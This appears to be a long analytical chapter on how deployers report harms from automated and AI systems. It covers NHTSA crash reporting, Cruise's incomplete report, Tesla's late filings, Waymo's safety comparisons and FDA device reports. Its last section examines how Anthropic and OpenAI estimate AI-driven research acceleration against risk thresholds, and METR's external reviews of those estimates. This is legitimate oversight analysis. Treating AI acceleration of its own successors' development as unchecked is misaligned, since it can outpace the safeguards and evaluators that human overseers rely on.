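Even if every reviewer had counted the same thing, the cases would be unrepresentative, because reviewers tend to investigate where they suspect trouble. Members of Congress asked GAO to look into the IRS. Sub-postmasters sued because they had lost their money and reputations. People have little reason to investigate a deployer whose statements match its records.

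Published cases can overstate how often deployers are wrong, because reviewers choose which claims to check and journalists then choose which results to report. Suppose 1,000 deployers each make a claim and 50 of the claims (5%) are wrong. Reviewers follow up complaints and check 100 claims, including 40 of the wrong ones, so 40% of the claims they check are wrong. Journalists then report 36 of those 40 errors but only six of the 60 confirmed claims. In the published cases, 86% of the claims are wrong, even though every review and article was accurate.

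The checks differ in how far they escape this problem.

| Check | What it covered | Whole population or neutral sample? |
|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues on bias audits | 391 employers from a list of 511 | Random sample, but the list included known publishers of audits |
| State Comptroller on the hiring law | 32 companies that the city had already examined | Depends on how the city chose them |
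| GAO on federal inventories, 2023 | All 23 large civilian agencies | Whole population |
| GAO on the SBA and the IRS, 2026 | One agency each | No |
| Multicenter study of Epic's second version | 227,091 stays in four health systems | Very large, but not a random sample of hospitals |
| Michigan's completed review | More than 62,000 fraud penalties that nobody had appealed | Nearly whole for those penalties, but in one notorious system |
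| High Court and inquiry on Horizon | One organization, after years of complaints | No |

GAO's 2023 review is the best of these for estimating a rate, because it included agencies that were not under suspicion. But it provides the least evidence about cause and effect, since it mainly checked whether agencies had filled in their forms properly. Michigan's review tested tens of thousands of much more important claims, but its result applies to one system in one state. Reviewing every case avoided selection bias within that system, but not in the choice of which system to review.

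Reviewers who check every claim do confirm some of them. Five of the 20 federal lists were comprehensive, and as of May 2017 Michigan had upheld 7,582 of the 14,454 findings in its second batch, slightly more than half. Both results received little attention compared with the failures. Vehicle crash reports avoid part of the selection problem where companies must file them whether or not anyone suspects a fault. For most other uses of AI, estimating an overall error rate would require auditing randomly chosen deployers and publishing all the results, including the uneventful ones.

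## What mandatory vehicle and medical device reports show

In the United States, medical device makers have had to report deaths and serious injuries since the 1980s, and companies that make or run automated vehicles have had to report crashes since 2021. These are the longest-running systems in which companies report harm involving automated products. Vehicle companies must report certain crashes if the automation was in use, whatever the cause, while device makers and hospitals must first judge whether the device may have contributed to the harm.

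### Which crashes companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has a Standing General Order under which it collects reports of crashes involving either of two kinds of technology. An *automated driving system*, such as the one in a robotaxi, can do all the driving in at least some conditions. A *driver-assistance system*, as the term is used here, can steer and control speed at the same time, but a person must pay attention throughout.

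Only companies named in the order have to report, and there were 106 of them in May 2026. For a private car with driver assistance, the maker has to report but the owner does not. For a robotaxi, the reporter may be the maker, the operator or a company that is both, such as Waymo, which develops its driving system and runs the fleet.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 16, 2025, makes a crash on a public road reportable if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended, and the crash had one of the outcomes the order lists.

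| Outcome | Automated driving system | Driver-assistance system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a person taken to hospital, an air bag deployed, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report for this alone |
| Other damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
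| Smaller damage, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |

The deadlines start when the company learns of the crash. Before the 2025 amendment relaxed the rules, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes, and they had to report every crash involving an automated driving system and driver-assistance crashes that ended in a tow. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the agency often took several days to follow up on the one-day reports anyway. Consumer Reports criticized the loss of the tow-away reports. In *Agency Information Collection Activities*, published in May 2026, NHTSA said it would keep the order in its current form for now and planned to write it into regulations.

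### What the trigger settles and what it leaves open

The order has an *event trigger*, meaning that the duty to report begins when a defined event occurs while the system is in use. Suppose a driver takes over from a driver-assistance system ten seconds before hitting a parked truck, and the air bags deploy. Under NHTSA's order, the maker has to report the crash whether or not its system caused it. Under a causal trigger like the EU's, the maker could argue that it had nothing to report because the driver was in control. The 30-second window allows for confusion during the handover, and the system counts as engaged even if the driver tried to switch it on and it didn't turn on.

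A company also can't delay its report until it has confirmed what happened. An allegation in a lawsuit, a customer's complaint or a news story is enough to start the reporting period. NHTSA wrote its definition of a crash partly to limit "subjective judgment calls" by the companies.

Companies must still make some judgments. If a robotaxi brakes suddenly and the van behind it swerves into a lamppost, the robotaxi company must decide whether its car contributed, unless somebody has already alleged that it did. The company may also have to estimate whether a dented door will cost more than $1,000 to repair, and it must decide what to include in the written narrative. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page where the agency publishes the data, notes that companies have sometimes even reported the wrong type of automation, listing driver-assistance systems as automated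 driving systems and vice versa.

The trigger does not ensure that a company learns of a crash, just as hospitals can fail to notice patient harm. A robotaxi company usually gets detailed data from its cars. The maker of a private car may hear of a crash only if the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that driver assistance was on. A company that monitors more closely can therefore appear to have more incidents, as in the surveys of executives.

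This makes it hard to interpret Tesla's large share of the reports. Lambert (2026) calculates in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla files about 85% of all driver-assistance crash reports, nearly 4,000 so far. Tesla's cars can transmit crash data, and Lambert believes their owners drive more miles with driver assistance than other companies' customers. The order does not require companies to report mileage, so nobody can calculate crash rates from these data alone.

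Some commenters asked NHTSA in 2026 to require mileage figures or independent verification. The agency declined both requests, arguing that the order is an early-warning system and that verification would delay the reports. It looks for missing crashes in police reports, news stories and consumer complaints, and can open an investigation. This approach is a reasonable way to find crashes worth investigating, but it leaves the companies largely responsible for the routine accuracy of their reports.

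### Cruise's account of its October 2023 crash

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, reported a crash on time but left out the most important fact, that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise was responsible for both the technology and the fleet. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco threw the pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran her over and stopped. The Cruise car did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

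By the next morning, Cruise's leaders and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to Luu's notes on an investigation by a law firm. But staff didn't mention the dragging when they described the crash to NHTSA that morning. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California describes what followed in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Staff tried to show a video of the crash, but a technical problem kept the part with the dragging from playing. That afternoon, Cruise filed a written report that omitted the dragging, although the form specifically called for details of what happened after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the full video the same day, but did not correct the omission in a second report ten days after the crash. It disclosed the dragging in an updated report the following month, according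 to the Products Liability Law Reporter.

Cruise said it had meant to let the video "speak for itself" and had expected officials to ask questions. Handing over the video fits that explanation better than a plan to hide everything from the regulator. But the explanation does not excuse the written reports, and Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Fortune reported in January 2024 that the law firm found Cruise had shown the media an incomplete video because it was fixated on shifting blame to the human driver.

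Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA. SFist (2024) reports a further $112,500 fine from the California Public Utilities Commission, which brings the total to about $2.1 million. Other consequences probably cost Cruise more. Fortune reported that California's motor vehicle department revoked Cruise's license, and that the company suspended driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars. When Cruise reviewed its earlier reports to NHTSA, it added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

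The event trigger worked as intended here. A human driver had struck the woman first, so under a causal trigger Cruise might have argued that its car did not cause the crash. Instead it had to file a report. But the report left out that the car had moved with the woman underneath it, which anyone who had watched the video knew without making a causal judgment.

Outsiders would find a similar omission by Tesla much harder to spot. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative. Lambert found that Tesla withholds 99.9% of its narratives, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. NHTSA can still read the full reports. Lambert has tried to identify fatal crashes by matching the remaining details, such as city, time and car model, with local news coverage.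 A match can show that Tesla reported a crash, but not how Tesla described it.

### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into crash reports that Tesla had filed several months or more after the crashes. At the time, companies generally had to report a crash within one or five days of learning of it. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) lists more than 120 of the late reports. Tesla blamed the delays on a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed.

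That explanation is plausible, but it leaves unclear when Tesla learned of each crash. If a car transmitted data about a crash in March and no employee looked at it until September, the company might date its knowledge to either month. For some reports, Tesla gave its source as an "Internal Data Process Review". A month later, NHTSA asked in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) when Tesla had first received notice of each crash and what its employees had done to find it. NHTSA also asked about system outages, faulty communication modules in the cars, and allegations that Tesla had never reported some crashes described in customers' claims.

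A separate investigation found that some crash reports might be missing, in addition to those filed late. It concerned crashes involving Full Self-Driving, a Tesla driver-assistance system, in glare, fog and other conditions that impair its cameras. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labeling had prevented it from identifying these crashes consistently. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concluded that Tesla could have under-reported them during part of the period.

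One of these crashes, on November 28, 2023, killed someone. Tesla reported it seven months later, on June 27, 2024, and the next day began work on an update to the software that detects when the cameras can't see properly. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents NHTSA had identified, so a delay in recognizing such crashes could matter to other drivers. The timing does not prove, however, that an earlier report would have led to an earlier fix.

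### How missing mileage produced a 40% improvement

NHTSA had relied on misleading Tesla data before the order existed. In January 2017, the agency closed an investigation into a fatal Florida crash and published a comparison of crash rates before and after Tesla installed Autosteer, its lane-keeping software, in customers' cars. In that comparison, crashes in which air bags deployed fell from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles, almost 40%. NHTSA did the calculation using figures Tesla supplied.

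Quality Control Systems, a small statistical research firm, sued for the data and published a reanalysis in 2019. It found that about 29,000 of the 43,781 cars lacked the information needed to work out how far they had driven before Autosteer was installed. NHTSA had in effect counted those cars as having driven no miles in that period, but had still counted their crashes, which made up 18 of the 86 crashes before installation.

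The effect is easy to reproduce with invented numbers. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive 10,000 miles before Autosteer and 10,000 miles after it, and ten of them crash in each period. The true rate is one crash per million miles both times. Now suppose that the earlier mileage is missing for 400 cars, four of which crashed in that period. If an analyst enters zero for the missing miles but keeps the four crashes, the calculation becomes

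rate before = 10 crashes / 6 million miles = 1.67 per million miles

rate after = 10 crashes / 10 million miles = 1 per million miles

The crash rate appears to have fallen by 40%, although nothing changed. This can happen without anyone inventing or concealing a crash.

Quality Control Systems examined the 5,714 cars with complete mileage records and found that their crash rate had risen by 59% after Autosteer was installed. Tesla objected that these cars were a small part of the fleet. The objection is sound because cars with complete records may differ from the rest, so the reanalysis does not establish that Autosteer made Teslas more dangerous. But it shows that NHTSA's figure was no evidence that Autosteer made them safer.

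Even complete mileage data would not have shown whether Autosteer reduced crashes. The comparison covered all driving after installation, including miles when Autosteer was off, and drivers' habits or other software could also have changed. NHTSA said in 2018 that the comparison had been cursory and had not assessed whether Autosteer was effective. By then, Tesla had been citing the 40% figure as a government finding for more than a year.

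### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's safety figures have held up better. The company compared its crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 with an estimate for human drivers, and found 82% fewer crashes involving an injury, as Fortune reported in November 2026. The calculation is

reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crashes per mile / human drivers' crashes per mile)

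A comparison of Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers uses four numbers, a crash count and a mileage figure for each, and outsiders can check some of them better than others. Waymo must report its injury crashes to NHTSA, and researchers can match those reports to data the company publishes. Its mileage comes from its own records. NHTSA's order doesn't require companies to report mileage, but California regulators collect it for robotaxi services in the state, which allows a partial check. Official crash records and traffic estimates for human drivers are public, but making a fair comparison from them requires several choices.

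Waymo's researchers have described those choices in published studies. They take police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven from the areas where Waymo operates, and restrict both to similar vehicles and roads. They then give more weight to the parts of a city where Waymo drives most. Finally, they raise the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes, using a federal estimate that police records miss about 32% of injury crashes.

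The last step favors Waymo, but Waymo has far fewer injury crashes even without it. Suppose that after the correction, human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance and Waymo has 18 over the same distance. Without the correction, human drivers would have 68, and Waymo's 18 would still be 74% fewer. Only very large errors in Waymo's own numbers could also explain the difference. If its cars crashed as often as human drivers, Waymo would have had to leave out 82% of its injury crashes or overstate its mileage more than fivefold.

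The reporting rules may make Waymo look worse in comparisons with human drivers. Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher in Virginia, has warned that databases of automated and human crashes use different reporting thresholds. A robotaxi company must report an injury that someone alleges but has not proven, whereas a human driver may exchange insurance details after a crash and never call the police.

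People also disagree about which human drivers Waymo should be compared with. The average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking. Someone deciding whether to take a Waymo or drive home sober in a new car needs a different comparison. As an illustration, if sober drivers in new cars had half as many injury crashes as the average, Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 64%.

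The evidence about deaths is weaker. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that robotaxis need far more miles before anyone can compare their fatality rates with those of human drivers. At the US average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about three deaths in 270 million miles. An equally dangerous fleet would have one death or none about one time in six. City streets also differ from the national road network, so the injury result does not show whether Waymo prevents deaths.

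Insurance claims provide a second reporting channel. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a comparison covering 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human-driven vehicles. Waymo's involvement means the study was not fully independent, but claimants have their own reasons to report injuries. Both the claims and the crash reports show a large reduction.

### When a medical device may have contributed

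Medical device manufacturers have to judge causation before they report. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a report when information reasonably suggests that a device "may have caused or contributed to" a death or serious injury. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if they happened again.

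Hospitals, as users of the devices, have a separate duty to report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days, and a serious injury to the manufacturer. They do not have to report malfunctions that harmed nobody.

A device counts as contributing to a harm if it may have been a factor, and the rules expressly include poor design, unclear labeling and user error. If the FDA regulated our hypothetical hospital's triage software as a device, the hospital could not avoid reporting a patient's death merely because a nurse had accepted the software's low score.

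A company or hospital does not have to report an event if a person qualified to make a medical judgment, such as a physician, could reasonably conclude that the device did not cause or contribute to the harm. The physician may be right, but has to answer the same counterfactual question that the hospital found difficult on the insurer's form. Under the rules, a report is also not an admission that the device caused the harm. This makes suspicions easier to report, but the database then mixes well-supported suspicions with weak ones.

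A company can also disclose a death without classifying it as one. Lalani and colleagues (2021, *JAMA Internal Medicine*) searched the narratives in the FDA's device database for phrases such as "patient died" and found about 290,000 reports containing terms associated with death. The reporters had classified a little over half of these as deaths and most of the others as injuries or malfunctions. After reading a sample, the researchers estimated that about 23% of those not classified as deaths also described a patient's death. That is more than 31,000 reports, or about one in six of all those describing a death.

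The FDA reviews every report classified as a death, but not every report in the other categories, so a report's classification can determine whether anyone reads its narrative closely. Lalani and colleagues' results do not show that the devices caused those deaths. A manufacturer may have chosen "malfunction" because it believed the patient had died of an underlying disease. But in that case, the manufacturer's judgment about the cause determined how the FDA handled the report, even though the death was in the narrative.

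### The dispute over a surgical navigation system

In February 2026, Reuters reported on TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. A Johnson & Johnson business added AI to it in 2021, and Integra LifeSciences later bought that business. In about three years before the AI was added, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards, it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and other adverse events. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, most of them in cases where the system allegedly misled surgeons about where their instruments were. Two patients who had strokes sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries.

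Integra replied that the reports showed only that surgeons had been using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence linked the system or its AI to the injuries. Reuters also described the reports as unconfirmed and acknowledged that they cannot establish a cause.

Integra's first point would fit a rule triggered by the event alone, such as NHTSA's, better than it fits the FDA's. A manufacturer that files a mandatory injury report with the FDA has information suggesting that its device may have contributed, or has at least not ruled it out. But companies may report out of caution, and the device may have contributed for reasons unrelated to its AI, such as a surgeon setting it up incorrectly or a sensor failing. Integra may be right that the reports do not prove that the AI caused the injuries, but they are also no evidence that it didn't.

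The increase in reports after 2021 is some evidence against the AI, but it is weaker than it looks. The FDA had received fewer than three reports a year and then received about 25. If surgeons performed nine times as many operations with the system, the rate per operation would not have changed. Publicity or lawsuits could also have prompted more reports. Integra could help clarify the AI's role by publishing how many operations surgeons performed each year with each software version. The case against the AI would be much stronger if hospitals installed the AI version on different dates and reports per operation rose sharply at each hospital when it did. For the two patients who had strokes, investigators would still need the logs and images from their operations to compare where TruDi showed the instruments with where they actually were.

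## How AI companies judge the effects of their own models

Anthropic and OpenAI are deployers as well as providers, because their staff use the companies' models to write code, run experiments and monitor the training of new models. Both companies have tried to estimate how much this speeds up their research. Anthropic knows how quickly its models improved over the past year, but not how quickly they would have improved if its researchers hadn't used them.

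The estimate matters for safety because models that speed up research help to produce their successors, perhaps faster than anyone can test them or build safeguards. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that this may become a problem at "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates", according to SiliconANGLE, a technology news site. The company has reasons to err in either direction, since a large speedup impresses customers and investors but also brings the company closer to a threshold that would require more safety work.

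### From a staff survey to a risk level

Anthropic came to rely on its employees' opinions because its tests had stopped being informative. Once a model passes nearly every task in a test, the test can't measure further improvement. Claude Opus 4.5 was already close to that point in late 2025, as wunan, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, pointed out from its system card. A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and risks. This one also gave heavy users' estimates of how much the model had raised their productivity. The median estimate was a factor of two and the mean was above three, so a few people must have reported very large gains.

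Survey results depend on who answers. In another staff survey, Anthropic employees reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive. That gain was half the median among the heavy users, though the models and the wording may also have differed.

With the next model, Opus 4.6, a survey of 16 employees became Anthropic's main evidence for a risk level. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, so it could not automate AI research. Anthropic relied mainly on the survey for the first step because most of its tests of autonomous work were no longer very informative. AI research was the field it understood best and its early proxy for other fields, so it concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from the model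 automating research in any field was very low.

The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Eleven participants chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five did not. Anthropic then contacted those five and said they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Its risk report stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

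One of the five had never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but the correct result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as negative. It dropped the objection from a second version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

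Later surveys gave much larger estimates. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 employees was that a newer model, Mythos Preview, had raised their output fourfold, according to The Decoder. In October, staff who voted with emoji in informal Slack polls thought, on average, that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

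| Model | Who answered | What they judged | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Heavy users | Their own productivity | Median 2 times, mean above 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 16 employees | Whether it could replace an entry-level researcher within three months | 15 below 50%, one missing |
| Mythos Preview | 130 employees | Their own output | Median 4 times |
| Most capable internal model, October 2026 | Voters in Slack polls | Speed at their own work | Average about 12 times |

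The models certainly improved, but the respondents and the questions changed too, so the rise from 2 to 12 doesn't measure the improvement.

### METR's objections to the survey

METR thought the survey of 16 people provided little evidence about the overall risk. Someone who put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 1%, so a company can hardly use the answers to call the risk very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

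Following up only with the people whose answers implied a higher risk can also distort the result. Suppose that 100 employees take the survey, 30 of them really think the model meets the threshold, and one in ten of each group ticks the wrong box. At first, 34 people appear to think the model meets it (27 who do and seven who don't). If the company questions those 34 and corrects every mistake it finds, the count falls to 27, which is too low because nobody contacts the three who ticked "unlikely" by mistake. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of those conversations.

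The survey's wording may have pushed answers in the same direction. Employees read in the opening line that the survey was a main input in deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stricter safeguards. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

METR's broadest objection drew on its own 2025 trial, in which developers believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. METR doubted that Anthropic's employees were any better at judging AI's effect on their work, and it especially doubted their opinions of what a model they had barely used could do with the best possible tools.

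However, the developers' error in that trial would make a company overestimate this risk. If Anthropic's staff overrate AI and 15 of them still doubt that it can replace a junior colleague, their doubts are somewhat reassuring. But the wording and the follow-ups would have biased the answers toward underestimating the risk, and nobody knows which effect was larger.

Even a correct answer to the survey question would not have shown whether AI could dramatically speed up progress. If AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analyzed the results while people only chose the direction, it could not fully replace a researcher, but progress could still become dramatically faster.

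METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, even though the survey did little to support it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, which might make readers worry about what METR left out, but it allowed the review to be published despite the criticism in it.

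### The case for taking staff estimates seriously

METR's 2025 trial tested tools that are now old, and AI companies now have much stronger models. These companies' records also show large changes in what their staff produce. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic called this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

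Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that even so, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Kwa tried several standard economic models, and all of them gave a factor above two. To see how such an argument works, take a simple model in which

research output = (amount of code)ᵃ × (amount of other work)¹⁻ᵃ

and a is the importance of code. If a is 0.5 and the other work stays the same, eight times as much code raises output by a factor of √8, or 2.8. The weak point is Kwa's assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If AI needs twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold and output only doubles. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

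Staff also see things that outsiders don't. Anthropic sent METR internal data, including examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 had made, and METR said this material added meaningful evidence that the risk was lower. If a researcher reports that the model misread last week's results, a colleague can look up what happened, which makes the report easier to check than a forecast, such as the researcher's estimate of the chance that the model could replace a colleague.

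Anthropic itself doesn't fully trust its surveys. It thought the true gain from Mythos Preview was somewhat below the median estimate of fourfold, and cited METR's research as a reason. Errors in the surveys matter less now that the surveys are one input among several than they did in the February risk report, where the survey was the main evidence.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR later examined the speedup itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes work from August 12 to October 29 by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

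The data covered unreleased models and included the dates when most employees got access to them. An outsider who sees only public launches can't tell that staff are already using a better model to build the next one. But METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it worked from scores that Anthropic had recorded.

Its main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score:

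acceleration = (points gained per month since October 2025) / (points gained per month from March 2024 to October 2025)

METR's estimate was 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Brinsa, that interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

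Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. They would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

This estimates how much faster progress became, but METR also had to judge why. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason. It thought causes other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. That figure is METR's opinion, informed by internal evidence. Anthropic's employees disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

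The Slack polls' factor of 12 and METR's factor of two could both be right, because they measure different things. If staff work takes up a share f of the time needed to produce a better model, and AI makes that work s times as fast, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI makes steps that took 55% of the total time 12 times faster, the work as a whole gets only about twice as fast, because the company still has to wait for training runs and other steps that are no faster than before. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, so the true speedup on the faster steps may be well below 12.

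### The dispute over a factor of two

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version, which was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

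In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment in November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

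Part of the disagreement may be over whether "doubling" refers to the overall pace of progress or to AI's effect on that pace. If the old pace is 1, METR's October figures put the new pace at 2. If AI explains 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI has multiplied it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. Anthropic could then truthfully say that AI had not doubled the speed of its research, even though the pace of progress had doubled.

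Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to determine. He also acknowledged that Anthropic's redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, and METR could say where the redactions affected its findings. But readers have to trust METR's judgment about evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

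METR disclosed other limits on its independence. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of the METR team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions.

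### OpenAI's task success rates

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) includes figures on how often the company's agents finish the work researchers give them. It also covers researchers' views, code, experiments and a capabilities index. The table shows the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

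| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success also depended on the kind of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

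In an earlier report with the same main title, from September, OpenAI explained how it judged success. An AI agent classified how each task had turned out, and OpenAI counted only tasks for which it could find the true outcome. The hours a person would have needed were also an estimate.

If OpenAI used the same method in November, the excluded tasks could change the success rate a lot. Suppose researchers give agents 150 tasks, 100 have a clear outcome, and the agents complete 46 of those. The success rate for all 150 could be anywhere between 31% and 64%, depending on how many of the other 50 the agents completed. Tasks with unclear outcomes may well be harder, since research often involves questions with no obvious right answer.

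The mix of tasks can also change the overall success rate. If 20% of tasks are monitoring and 80% are writing code for running models, agents with the success rates above complete 36% of all tasks. If researchers learn what agents are good at and raise the share of monitoring to 60%, agents complete 57% without having improved at either task. OpenAI found that monitoring took up more of its agents' work between January and August, but also that researchers were handing over more complex tasks, which would lower the rate. The published increase could therefore understate or overstate the agents' progress.

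Even a perfectly measured success rate doesn't measure a model's effect on research. Researchers may hand over tasks they would otherwise have skipped, and finishing an analysis on Tuesday may not bring the next model any closer if the next training run can't start until Friday. OpenAI itself expected overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures. Its researchers were running more experiments, for example, but they also had much more computing power.

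Researchers can easily replace one resource with another, as an episode at OpenAI in August shows. The company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power used for certain Astra training experiments fell by 59% in a week. Staff made up for about 85% of the drop by moving computing power to other models. It would therefore have been badly wrong to count all the Astra computing as work that could not happen without Astra, although the replacement experiments may have been less valuable.

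In September, OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI set the goal, wrote its definition and judged whether it had met it. The definition requires a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention, which is consistent with the announcement because the definition allows for human direction and sets no minimum success rate.

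### What an outsider could check

Some of these measures would be easy to check if the companies allowed it, while others would stay uncertain even with full access.

| Measure | Who could check it |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores of released models | Anyone who can use the model |
| Benchmark scores of unreleased models | An evaluator the company lets in |
| Code merged, experiments run, money spent on agents | An auditor with the company's logs |
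| Share of tasks completed | An auditor who can grade a random sample of tasks again |
| How much faster staff think they work | Nobody, without a comparison experiment |
| AI's share of the acceleration | Nobody directly; an evaluator can only weigh the evidence |

Public models can be benchmarked without relying on staff opinion. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, use METR's own tests of such models to look for signs of faster AI research. But they warn that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure, the same problem that led Anthropic to survey its staff. Public models can also give an incomplete picture. Mowshowitz points out that they are consistent with Anthropic having made one big jump and otherwise progressed at its old pace, while the unreleased models are not.

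Outsiders can test unreleased models too. For an earlier report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). An evaluator with that access could rerun some of the benchmarks and compare the results with the company's scores.

The best check on the staff estimates would be an experiment inside the company. Anthropic could give a new internal model to a random half of its research teams a month before the rest, then have people who don't know which teams had it judge what each team achieved. METR hopes that short, intensive experiments will reduce the refusals that spoiled its second trial, and a month's delay is easier on researchers than giving up AI altogether. Because the experiment would compare a new model with an old one, it would not measure AI's total effect. It could also miss part of the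 new model's effect, because teams share code and compete for the same computing power.

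## What incident reporting rules require deployers to judge

Anthropic and OpenAI had some choice over which effects of their models to estimate and publish, but incident reporting laws leave deployers less choice. Under the EU AI Act, an employer or hospital that uses a *high-risk* system will have to decide quickly whether the system helped cause a serious harm. The high-risk category covers sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products.

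### Who has to tell whom in the EU

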